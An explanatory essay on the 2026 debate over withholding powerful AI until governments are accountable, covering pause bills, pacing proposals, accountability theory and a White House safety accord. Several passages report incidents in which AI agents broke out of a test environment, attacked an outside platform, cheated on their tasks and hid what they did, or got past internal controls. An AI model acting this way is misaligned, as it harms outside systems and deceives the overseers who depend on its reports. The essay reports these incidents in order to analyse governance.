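# Whether to withhold powerful AI until institutions are accountable or build it because rivals will

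## The question and its background

The dispute over withholding powerful artificial intelligence is about who would control it. The waiting argument is that nobody should build such systems, or hand them over, until the governments and companies that would control them are accountable to others for their conduct. The rivalry argument is that one's own side should build them because a worse rival will if it doesn't. In American politics, the rival is nearly always China.

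Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed the concern behind the case for waiting in January 2026, although he builds the technology himself. He wrote in an essay that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the opposing case at an event in early September, when he said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

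A person can consistently think that no government is yet fit to hold powerful AI and that China's is the least fit. Amodei comes close to thinking both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes building too fast as reckless and warns that not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### Powerful AI and the companies that build it

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work and can act on its own, so that whoever controls it gains great economic, military or political power. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it is skilled at only one task and gives its owner no such power. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. A short commentary, *Dario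 Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties of these systems: they are smarter than top humans in most fields, act on their own over long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies of themselves, and run much faster than people do.

The commentary rates general intelligence, long independent work and coordination, three of the five, as still facing significant obstacles. An attack in the summer of 2026 casts doubt on that rating. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a group of OpenAI's software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) organised itself to break out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they hid what they were doing.

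People inside the industry think powerful AI is near. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in July 2026 that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could outperform the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Industry insiders have a stake in sounding impressive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public while its chief executive warned about the technology. Still, Zhao made his estimate while asking for a way to slow his own industry down, and companies don't usually promote themselves that way.

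A frontier developer is a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four top American developers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released models in the summer of 2026 that came close to the American frontier, according to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Anyone can download and run those models.

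The list is short because frontier models need enormous computing power, and few firms can get it. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of a frontier model. The best chips come from a supply chain of American and allied firms: Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC uses. The United States also uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports the paper's forecast that the Chinese firm Huawei will have only four percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and two percent in 2027. Anthropic wants the American lead in chips defended, so it had a motive to choose this figure. It also concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the quality of their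 models, though the size of the gap is disputed.

A handful of companies, and the two governments with authority over them, largely decide how powerful AI could be built or withheld in practice. People elsewhere live with the result but have little say in it. One Anthropic employee, Christian Ryan, signed the industry's July appeal to Washington "as a foreign national" and called an American-backed effort existential for the free world's liberties.

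### Why command is a political question

Powerful AI that follows orders serves whoever gives them. That person or government gains workers, analysts, censors and perhaps soldiers without having to persuade any human being to do those jobs. Quartz sums up Amodei's worry as power growing faster than institutions. Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack governments and corporations. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the grimmer possibilities from Amodei's writing, including swarms of armed drones that decide whom to kill and a state that can see everything anyone says or does. Any country with the technology could use it in these ways. The American government has already shown that it can decide who gets a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable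 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks because of export controls on the models themselves. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

Public debate conflates the fear that people will lose control of AI with the fear that people will misuse AI they do control. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned over concerns about loss of control, described the industry as building a mind at or above the human level "without understanding what it wants". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, separates the two problems because they have different remedies. Safeguards on a product make it harder for a user to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Careful training and tools for looking inside a model make it less likely that the model escapes its makers' control.

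If every AI system did exactly what its owner ordered, people would no longer have to fear losing control of AI. They would have more reason to fear its misuse by those in command, since an obedient system is as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. Product safeguards would not help much, because the people in command can switch them off. Equally, a government that answers fully to its parliament and courts could still lose control of a badly trained system. The argument about accountable institutions is mainly about misuse by people in control. Loss of control still comes up repeatedly, partly because haste makes accidents more likely and partly because accidents put AI on the front pages in 2026.

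### Why timing matters

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Amodei says this began to speed up progress drastically around the summer of 2026, at Anthropic and across the industry. The current model takes over some of the work people did to design and test new models, and better models can take over more of it, so each generation may arrive sooner than the last.

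A hypothetical example shows why this alarms both camps. A developer needs twelve months to build its first generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The developer finishes its first generation in month 12, its second in month 18 and its third in month 21. A rival that started six months later is half a generation behind in month 12 and one and a half generations behind in month 21, although it still trails by six months. Bessent fears this kind of widening gap. Those who want institutions to keep up face a related problem. If a regulator needs nine months to examine a model, it finishes examining the first generation in month 21, when the third appears. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

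Progress may be less smooth in practice. Making chips and running experiments takes time however capable the model is, and the industry employees who warned about the process in July 2026 admitted that its effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict.

### How the question reached governments in 2026

The idea of stopping AI development predates the present alarm. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for an immediate pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk. Amodei thinks the demand made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of models that act on their own by studying models too weak to do so.

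On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Willison counted 1,324 soon afterwards. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, and they left open when the tools should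 be used.

The difficulty they described is known as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the laboratories two days after the statement came out. Anthropic had made the same point about itself, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

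Investigators published their account of the Hugging Face attack in late August. On 1 September OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, and on 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) lists both announcements. Coxon went public the same week. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed measures ranging from outside inspectors inside companies to agreements between governments. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day.

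Most of this was about the fear of losing control. Amodei wanted time to make models safe, and added more briefly that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". Karpf, writing on 17 September, asked directly who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

President Donald Trump replied on 13 September. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said there could be "guardrails" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives,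 wanted Congress to act to slow development. It was an election year, and voters in both parties were already angry about the data centres that AI runs on.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium two days later. He said in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) that the country would lose its "edge to China", and that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without the government telling them to. He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. But he wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers, which goes beyond what self-regulation usually means.

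In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His remark that nothing else would matter came a few days before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reply to it. After the essay came out, he still put staying ahead first, but he also addressed talks with China and the laboratories' responsibility. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Bessent also said that the government would not shield the laboratories from liability, telling them "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). By 3 October, he was promising to propose a warning system for AI incidents to Beijing (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

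Chinese commentators saw less of a dispute here than Americans did. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Two articles that week in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, expanded on the complaint. In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University objected to any governance of AI that locks in existing advantages. In Qi's, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said of the American firms, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei promises a slowdown that would not sacrifice the American lead. The officials and experts in the two articles call for cooperation, but they do not offer to slow China's development.

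## What can be withheld, by whom and until when

Withholding AI means choosing not to develop, release or supply a system when one could. Anyone who proposes this has to decide what to withhold, who should withhold it, and what must happen before the withholding ends (the release condition). People who support a pause can disagree about all three.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, opposed it the same day. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). He rejected a permanent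 ban by one country acting alone.

Sanders's office had blurred a similar difference in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release for an earlier bill. The bill would stop data-centre construction in the United States whatever anyone else did. The press release listed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the people who had spoken in favour of slowing down, but Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei's support also depended on other countries pausing.

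### What to hold back

A ban on research would stop people from looking for better methods. A ban on training would let them think and publish but not run the long, costly computation that turns data into a working model. A developer that withholds release keeps a finished model in-house. One that withholds supply serves some customers and refuses others, as OpenAI did when American officials made it split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers.

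Legislators also try to restrict the inputs to AI development, partly because a building site is easier to see than a training run. Sanders's earlier bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines such a centre as a facility for developing or running AI models at scale, or one with a peak load above 20 megawatts and either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Developers could still train new models in the data centres they already have.

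### Who holds back

A single scientist can resign, as Jacob Coxon did. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two industry employees who instead endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill while still working for companies it would restrain: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Unlike a resignation, a law would bind every American laboratory at once.

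Companies have promised to hold back too. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists some of their promises. Meta would "stop development" and OpenAI would "halt further development" if their systems advanced beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay deploying new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. These promises are voluntary, so each company decides for itself when to act on them. Amodei doesn't think that is enough, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that one company's defection would put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely.

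States can hold back alone or together, and people disagree about which should come first. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". Amodei thinks the agreement should come before any American pause.

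### Until when

Any restriction on AI that isn't permanent needs a condition for ending it. The simplest condition is a date. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which could end even if nothing had been proved by then. Other restrictions would last until researchers show that the technology is safe, the public consents, a rival agrees to terms, or the institutions that would command AI become accountable, meaning that they have to explain themselves to others who can judge and punish them.

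A rival's agreement usually determines when a pause starts, and only indirectly when it ends. On 6 December 2026 Amodei wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two, but in the reported remarks he did not say what they would have to achieve before development resumed.

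A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because one of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that reason no longer applies if China stops too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would still count against a long pause. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be developed safely. He did not mention China in this separate condition, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it was met.

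### Bans and pauses

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories included Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. They wanted the prohibition to stand until there was "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it "safely and controllably".

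The word "controllably" does not specify who is in control. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would satisfy the scientists' condition. He would also satisfy the public's condition if the population approved, even if it approved only because censors had hidden the objections.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a pause that can end with a permanent ban. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at a million billion operations a second, would take about eleven and a half days to perform that many. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.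 After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The permanent ban covers more systems than its name suggests. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Powerful AI matches people at most intellectual work, so it would almost certainly fall under the ban, and it would stay banned however much government improved.

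The ban may also cover current models. Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had already said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they were right, those models would stay banned after the pause ended. Reason is a libertarian magazine sceptical of new federal departments, and a court might read "automate" more narrowly, but the sponsors' own words support Schlangen's reading. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone.

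In an interview on 6 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China, according to Popli (2026) in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. The chip measure would withhold a product from one country, while the other two would restrain Americans. She doesn't make the American pause conditional on a Chinese one. Her plan also includes an oversight agency and an AI Bill of Rights, according to McNamara (2026) in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*.

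In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) comes closest to saying that government itself has to improve, writing that the American government must "get its house in order". She wants a joint committee of both parties and both chambers with the power to pass laws and oversee the industry, modelled on the congressional committee that oversaw civilian and military nuclear technology from 1946. In a note the same day, she called the committee a "first step", which does not amount to a test for when the pause should end.

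### Limits on speed

Amodei's own proposals mostly hold back speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
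3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, but the other two depend on other people. In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block commercial releases and internal training or use. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A significantly more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Finally, capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

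Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the legal wait, while Anthropic has given itself 14. The difference matters a good deal if each generation of models speeds up work on the next. In the earlier example, where each generation takes half as long to build as the last, the fifth arrives a little after month 23 without a wait. If work on each new generation could start only 14 days after the last one was finished, the fifth would arrive around month 25, and with a 90-day wait, after month 35. A 90-day wait would also keep generations at least 90 days apart, however good the models became. Real delays would probably be shorter, because a developer could keep working with older models during the wait.

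On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it in stages (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

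They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and a better model scores lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Both criticisms are serious for a limit that competitors have strong reasons to get around.

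### Whether any proposal waits for accountable government

| Proposal | What to hold back | Who holds back | What ends it or permits the next step | Is government accountability a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and control, with public buy-in | No |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | New and upgraded AI data centres | The United States | Congress passes protective laws | No, though Congress must act |
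| Sanders–Casar pause | Training of 10²⁵ operations or more | The United States | The new department has staff and clear rules | Only that a regulator exists |
| Sanders–Casar ban | AI at or above the human level | The United States, then other states by agreement | Nothing | No |
| Slotkin's plan | The most advanced models, new data centres, chips for China | The United States | New guardrails, with a joint committee as the first step | Partly |
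| Amodei's steps and principles | Speed, and models that fail safety tests | Companies, then democracies, then all states | Safeguards catch up | No, though officials must follow a fair procedure |
| Amodei's December statement | Frontier development | All states, China included | China's agreement starts it | No |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability above an agreed level | Laboratories together | Developers show adequate safeguards | No |

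None of these proposals would withhold powerful AI until the government that would command it is properly accountable to others. Most would make companies accountable to the government. For example, the data-centre moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would last until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". According to the unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, such laws must provide for federal safety review, protection for workers and the environment, and community approval, among other things. Congress could meet all these requirements and still place few limits on what an intelligence agency does with AI.

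Amodei does include one restraint on officials. He wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they are not arbitrary or secret. This would protect companies from a capricious regulator, but it wouldn't protect citizens from a government that uses a model after approving it. Someone who argues for waiting could support several of these proposals to gain time, but would have to add the condition about government.

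### A model that stays inside the laboratory

A laboratory might train a model that is very good at AI research and at breaking into computers, decide that it is too dangerous to sell, and let only its own staff use it. The laboratory would then have withheld release and supply but not research or training, and its staff would still be using the model every day.

Anthropic came fairly close to this in November 2026. Its voluntary measures include pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. Staff can use a new model immediately for safety and security work, and must wait 14 days only for research on making future models more capable. Such internal use is valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average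 from 2021 to 2025. Amodei describes the new measures as experiments, so the company remains free to drop them.

The arrangement gives people outside the laboratory some protection from misuse, because a criminal can't buy the model and use it to attack a hospital. It protects them much less from accidents. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment without any customer asking them to.

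A laboratory that withholds a model but keeps using it gains power over everyone else. Suppose two laboratories are level and one builds a model that doubles the speed of research. If it sells the model to the other, they stay level, but if it keeps the model to itself for six months, it does a year's work and pulls six months ahead. Regulators and voters can't try the model, so they have to rely on its owner to tell them what it can do.

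Rules on internal use are a better remedy than releasing the model, which would spread the danger along with the power. The Sanders–Casar bill forbids covered systems whether people deploy them "internally or externally", and Amodei's principles would let the government block internal use as well. Evaluators inside the company would at least tell outsiders what was happening there. But a government that inspects an unreleased model also learns how useful it would be. If the government then becomes the only outside customer, it and the company both have the power, and the public still has none.

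### What a usable release condition needs

A release condition needs a usable test, a judge to apply it, and a default if the test is never passed. "Broad scientific consensus" is a weak test because nobody has said how many scientists must agree. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum, an opinion poll or an election fought mostly over other issues. A fully staffed department is easier to check, by counting vacancies, but also easier to manipulate. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the staff, and a president who liked AI could fill the posts with friends of the industry.

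Whoever decides when a model is ready for release should have little to gain from the decision. A laboratory judging its own model stands to earn money by approving it, while a regulator whose powers depend on the pause may find reasons to prolong it. The 2025 statement does not specify who should decide, so two governments could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

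Who benefits from delay depends on what happens by default. When Amodei's 60 or 90 days run out, the developer may proceed unless some other rule stops it, so the burden is on whoever wants more time. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, developers cannot resume until the department is ready, even if it never is. Opponents of a pause regard this possibility of a permanent halt as its worst feature, while some supporters would think a permanent halt the right result.

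A law could supply all three elements. It might halt training runs above a set size until inspectors have examined every frontier developer twice, a year apart, and published their findings. A panel of judges would rule on whether the inspections met the legal standard. If the panel had not ruled within three years, the pause would lapse unless the legislature voted to renew it. A legislator who feared AI more than delay would instead have the pause continue unless the legislature voted to end it. Even with the same inspections, a legislature too divided to act would let the pause end under the first version and continue under the second.

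## What would make an institution accountable enough

Anyone who wants to withhold AI until governments are accountable needs a definition of accountability that an outsider could check them against. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or a parliament.

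Suppose an army uses an AI system to choose targets and kills the wrong people. The general in charge is accountable to a parliamentary committee if it can summon him, question him, find him at fault and get him dismissed. He isn't accountable if he can ignore the summons, or read out a statement and leave without taking questions. Bovens requires only that the committee could punish him, so it has still held him to account if it hears his explanation and clears him.

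The consequence can be informal, such as publicity that ends a career, and a body other than the forum can impose it. For example, audit offices usually can't punish anyone, but they can expose waste to a parliament with the power to punish those responsible.

Grant and Keohane add in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) that both sides must broadly accept the standard of conduct and the forum's authority to judge. A country that bombs another is therefore not holding it to account, even if its leaders say it is. American export controls on chips may constrain China, but they don't make China accountable to the United States.

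Grant and Keohane also point out that accountability works after the fact. Impeachment, for example, punishes a president for something already done, whereas a veto stops a law before it takes effect. Fear of punishment can deter people in advance, but only if they expect the body that would punish them to survive. If a president used AI to make himself irremovable, Congress could not impeach him afterwards. A government that commands powerful AI therefore needs people who can block its decisions as well as people who can punish those who make them.

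### Qualities that resemble accountability

Transparency gives overseers information but no power to act on it. California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose what their models can do. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, neither law lets regulators halt a model's deployment. Even if a developer reported that its model was good at attacking power grids, the state could not stop the release.

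Legitimacy, the recognised right to hold power, doesn't guarantee accountability. People may fully accept a US Supreme Court justice's authority and still have almost no way to make her answer for a ruling, because voters can't remove her and the Senate has never removed a justice.

Competence is also separate from accountability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, may be better than any other government body at measuring how well a model can hack. But that skill does not help a company or citizen challenge a conclusion they think is wrong.

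Good intentions are easy to mistake for accountability. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It gave access to a few operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security considers the choice reasonable but stresses that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely.

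Bovens explains part of the confusion in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. People use "accountability" to mean either a virtue, the willingness to behave responsibly, or a mechanism through which others can make someone answer for their actions. Anthropic showed the virtue when it held Mythos back. The argument for waiting requires the mechanism, because accountability has to constrain leaders who lack the virtue.

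### Who can demand an answer

A democratic government answers to voters, the legislature, the courts and the press. Voters can remove it, but they judge years of decisions with a single vote. The legislature can summon ministers and refuse them money. Courts can overturn a decision only if it breaks the law, and a disastrous use of AI may be legal. The press can't force anyone to do anything, but the other three often learn of misconduct from it.

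These forums depend on a chain in which officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. If an agency hides its AI system's actions from its own minister, parliament cannot learn about them by questioning the minister.

A company answers to shareholders, customers and regulators. Grant and Keohane doubt that shareholders will object to conduct that profits the firm but harms outsiders. Customers can leave, as Nike learned when campaigners exposed conditions in its suppliers' factories, but they have little reason to leave an AI company whose model harmed somebody else. Bystanders therefore depend on courts and regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks, although Just Security criticizes it for letting them decide how much reduction is enough.

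China's regulators have had more formal power over AI products than America's. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules make companies accountable to the state without making the state accountable to the public, and they also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

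People abroad have the weakest claim. If an American AI system wrongly marks a Pakistani engineer as a terrorist, he can't vote against the president who approved it. Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may hold power to account. Under the delegation model, only those who entrusted the power-holder with power may do so, which excludes the engineer. Under the participation model, anyone the decision affects may do so, which includes him but also far too many others. By that standard, they observe, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

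"Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" (Grant and Keohane, 2005) lists seven mechanisms of accountability: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and reputational. A poor country that depends on loans has to answer to its lenders. But a great power doesn't need the money, and foreign courts have little power over it, so usually only its reputation and the opinion of other states can check it. These did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. Elections at home may make matters worse for foreigners, because voters can reward a government for moving harm abroad.

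Grant and Keohane found one major exception in the World Trade Organization, whose rulings bind even powerful members. It has since weakened. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and from December 2019 the appeals body had too few to hear cases.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

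1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

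The people who run the internal controls and the people who check them all work for the company. They can raise an alarm, but their managers decide whether to act on it, and those managers also want to ship the product. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Leading laboratories already had controls of the kind the accord recommends (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), but the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face got past one of them.

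An outside auditor is more independent, but the company chooses and pays it. If the auditor finds that the controls don't work, it can tell the board committee or resign, but it can't fine the company or stop a model. Financial auditors are in a similar position, but the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and regulators can punish an auditor who signs false accounts.

The board committee has the best claim to be a forum, because a board can normally dismiss the chief executive. But directors answer to shareholders, whose interests may differ from the public's. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who are supposed to oversee him need his votes to keep their seats.

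The government did not commit to penalizing companies that break the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", a phrase that doesn't explain how anyone would hold them accountable. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and its text mentions possible future laws.

In early December officials and the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is looser, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim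 to" have it meet by the same date. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire its auditor on time and show no results for years.

The dates do create some accountability. If a company hasn't hired an auditor by January, anyone can see that it broke its word, and Trump can embarrass it or deny it a contract. Bovens's definition of accountability allows for informal consequences and even self-imposed obligations. But the president is best placed to impose consequences, and he may be more inclined to punish a company for criticising him than for neglecting its controls. Like most proposals for holding AI back, the accord also covers only companies, not the officials who use their models.

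### The confidential review of new models

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Officials measure a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government and developer choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

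Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids using the scheme to create compulsory licences, so developers are only weakly accountable to the government. But officials can delay a model in other ways, as the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

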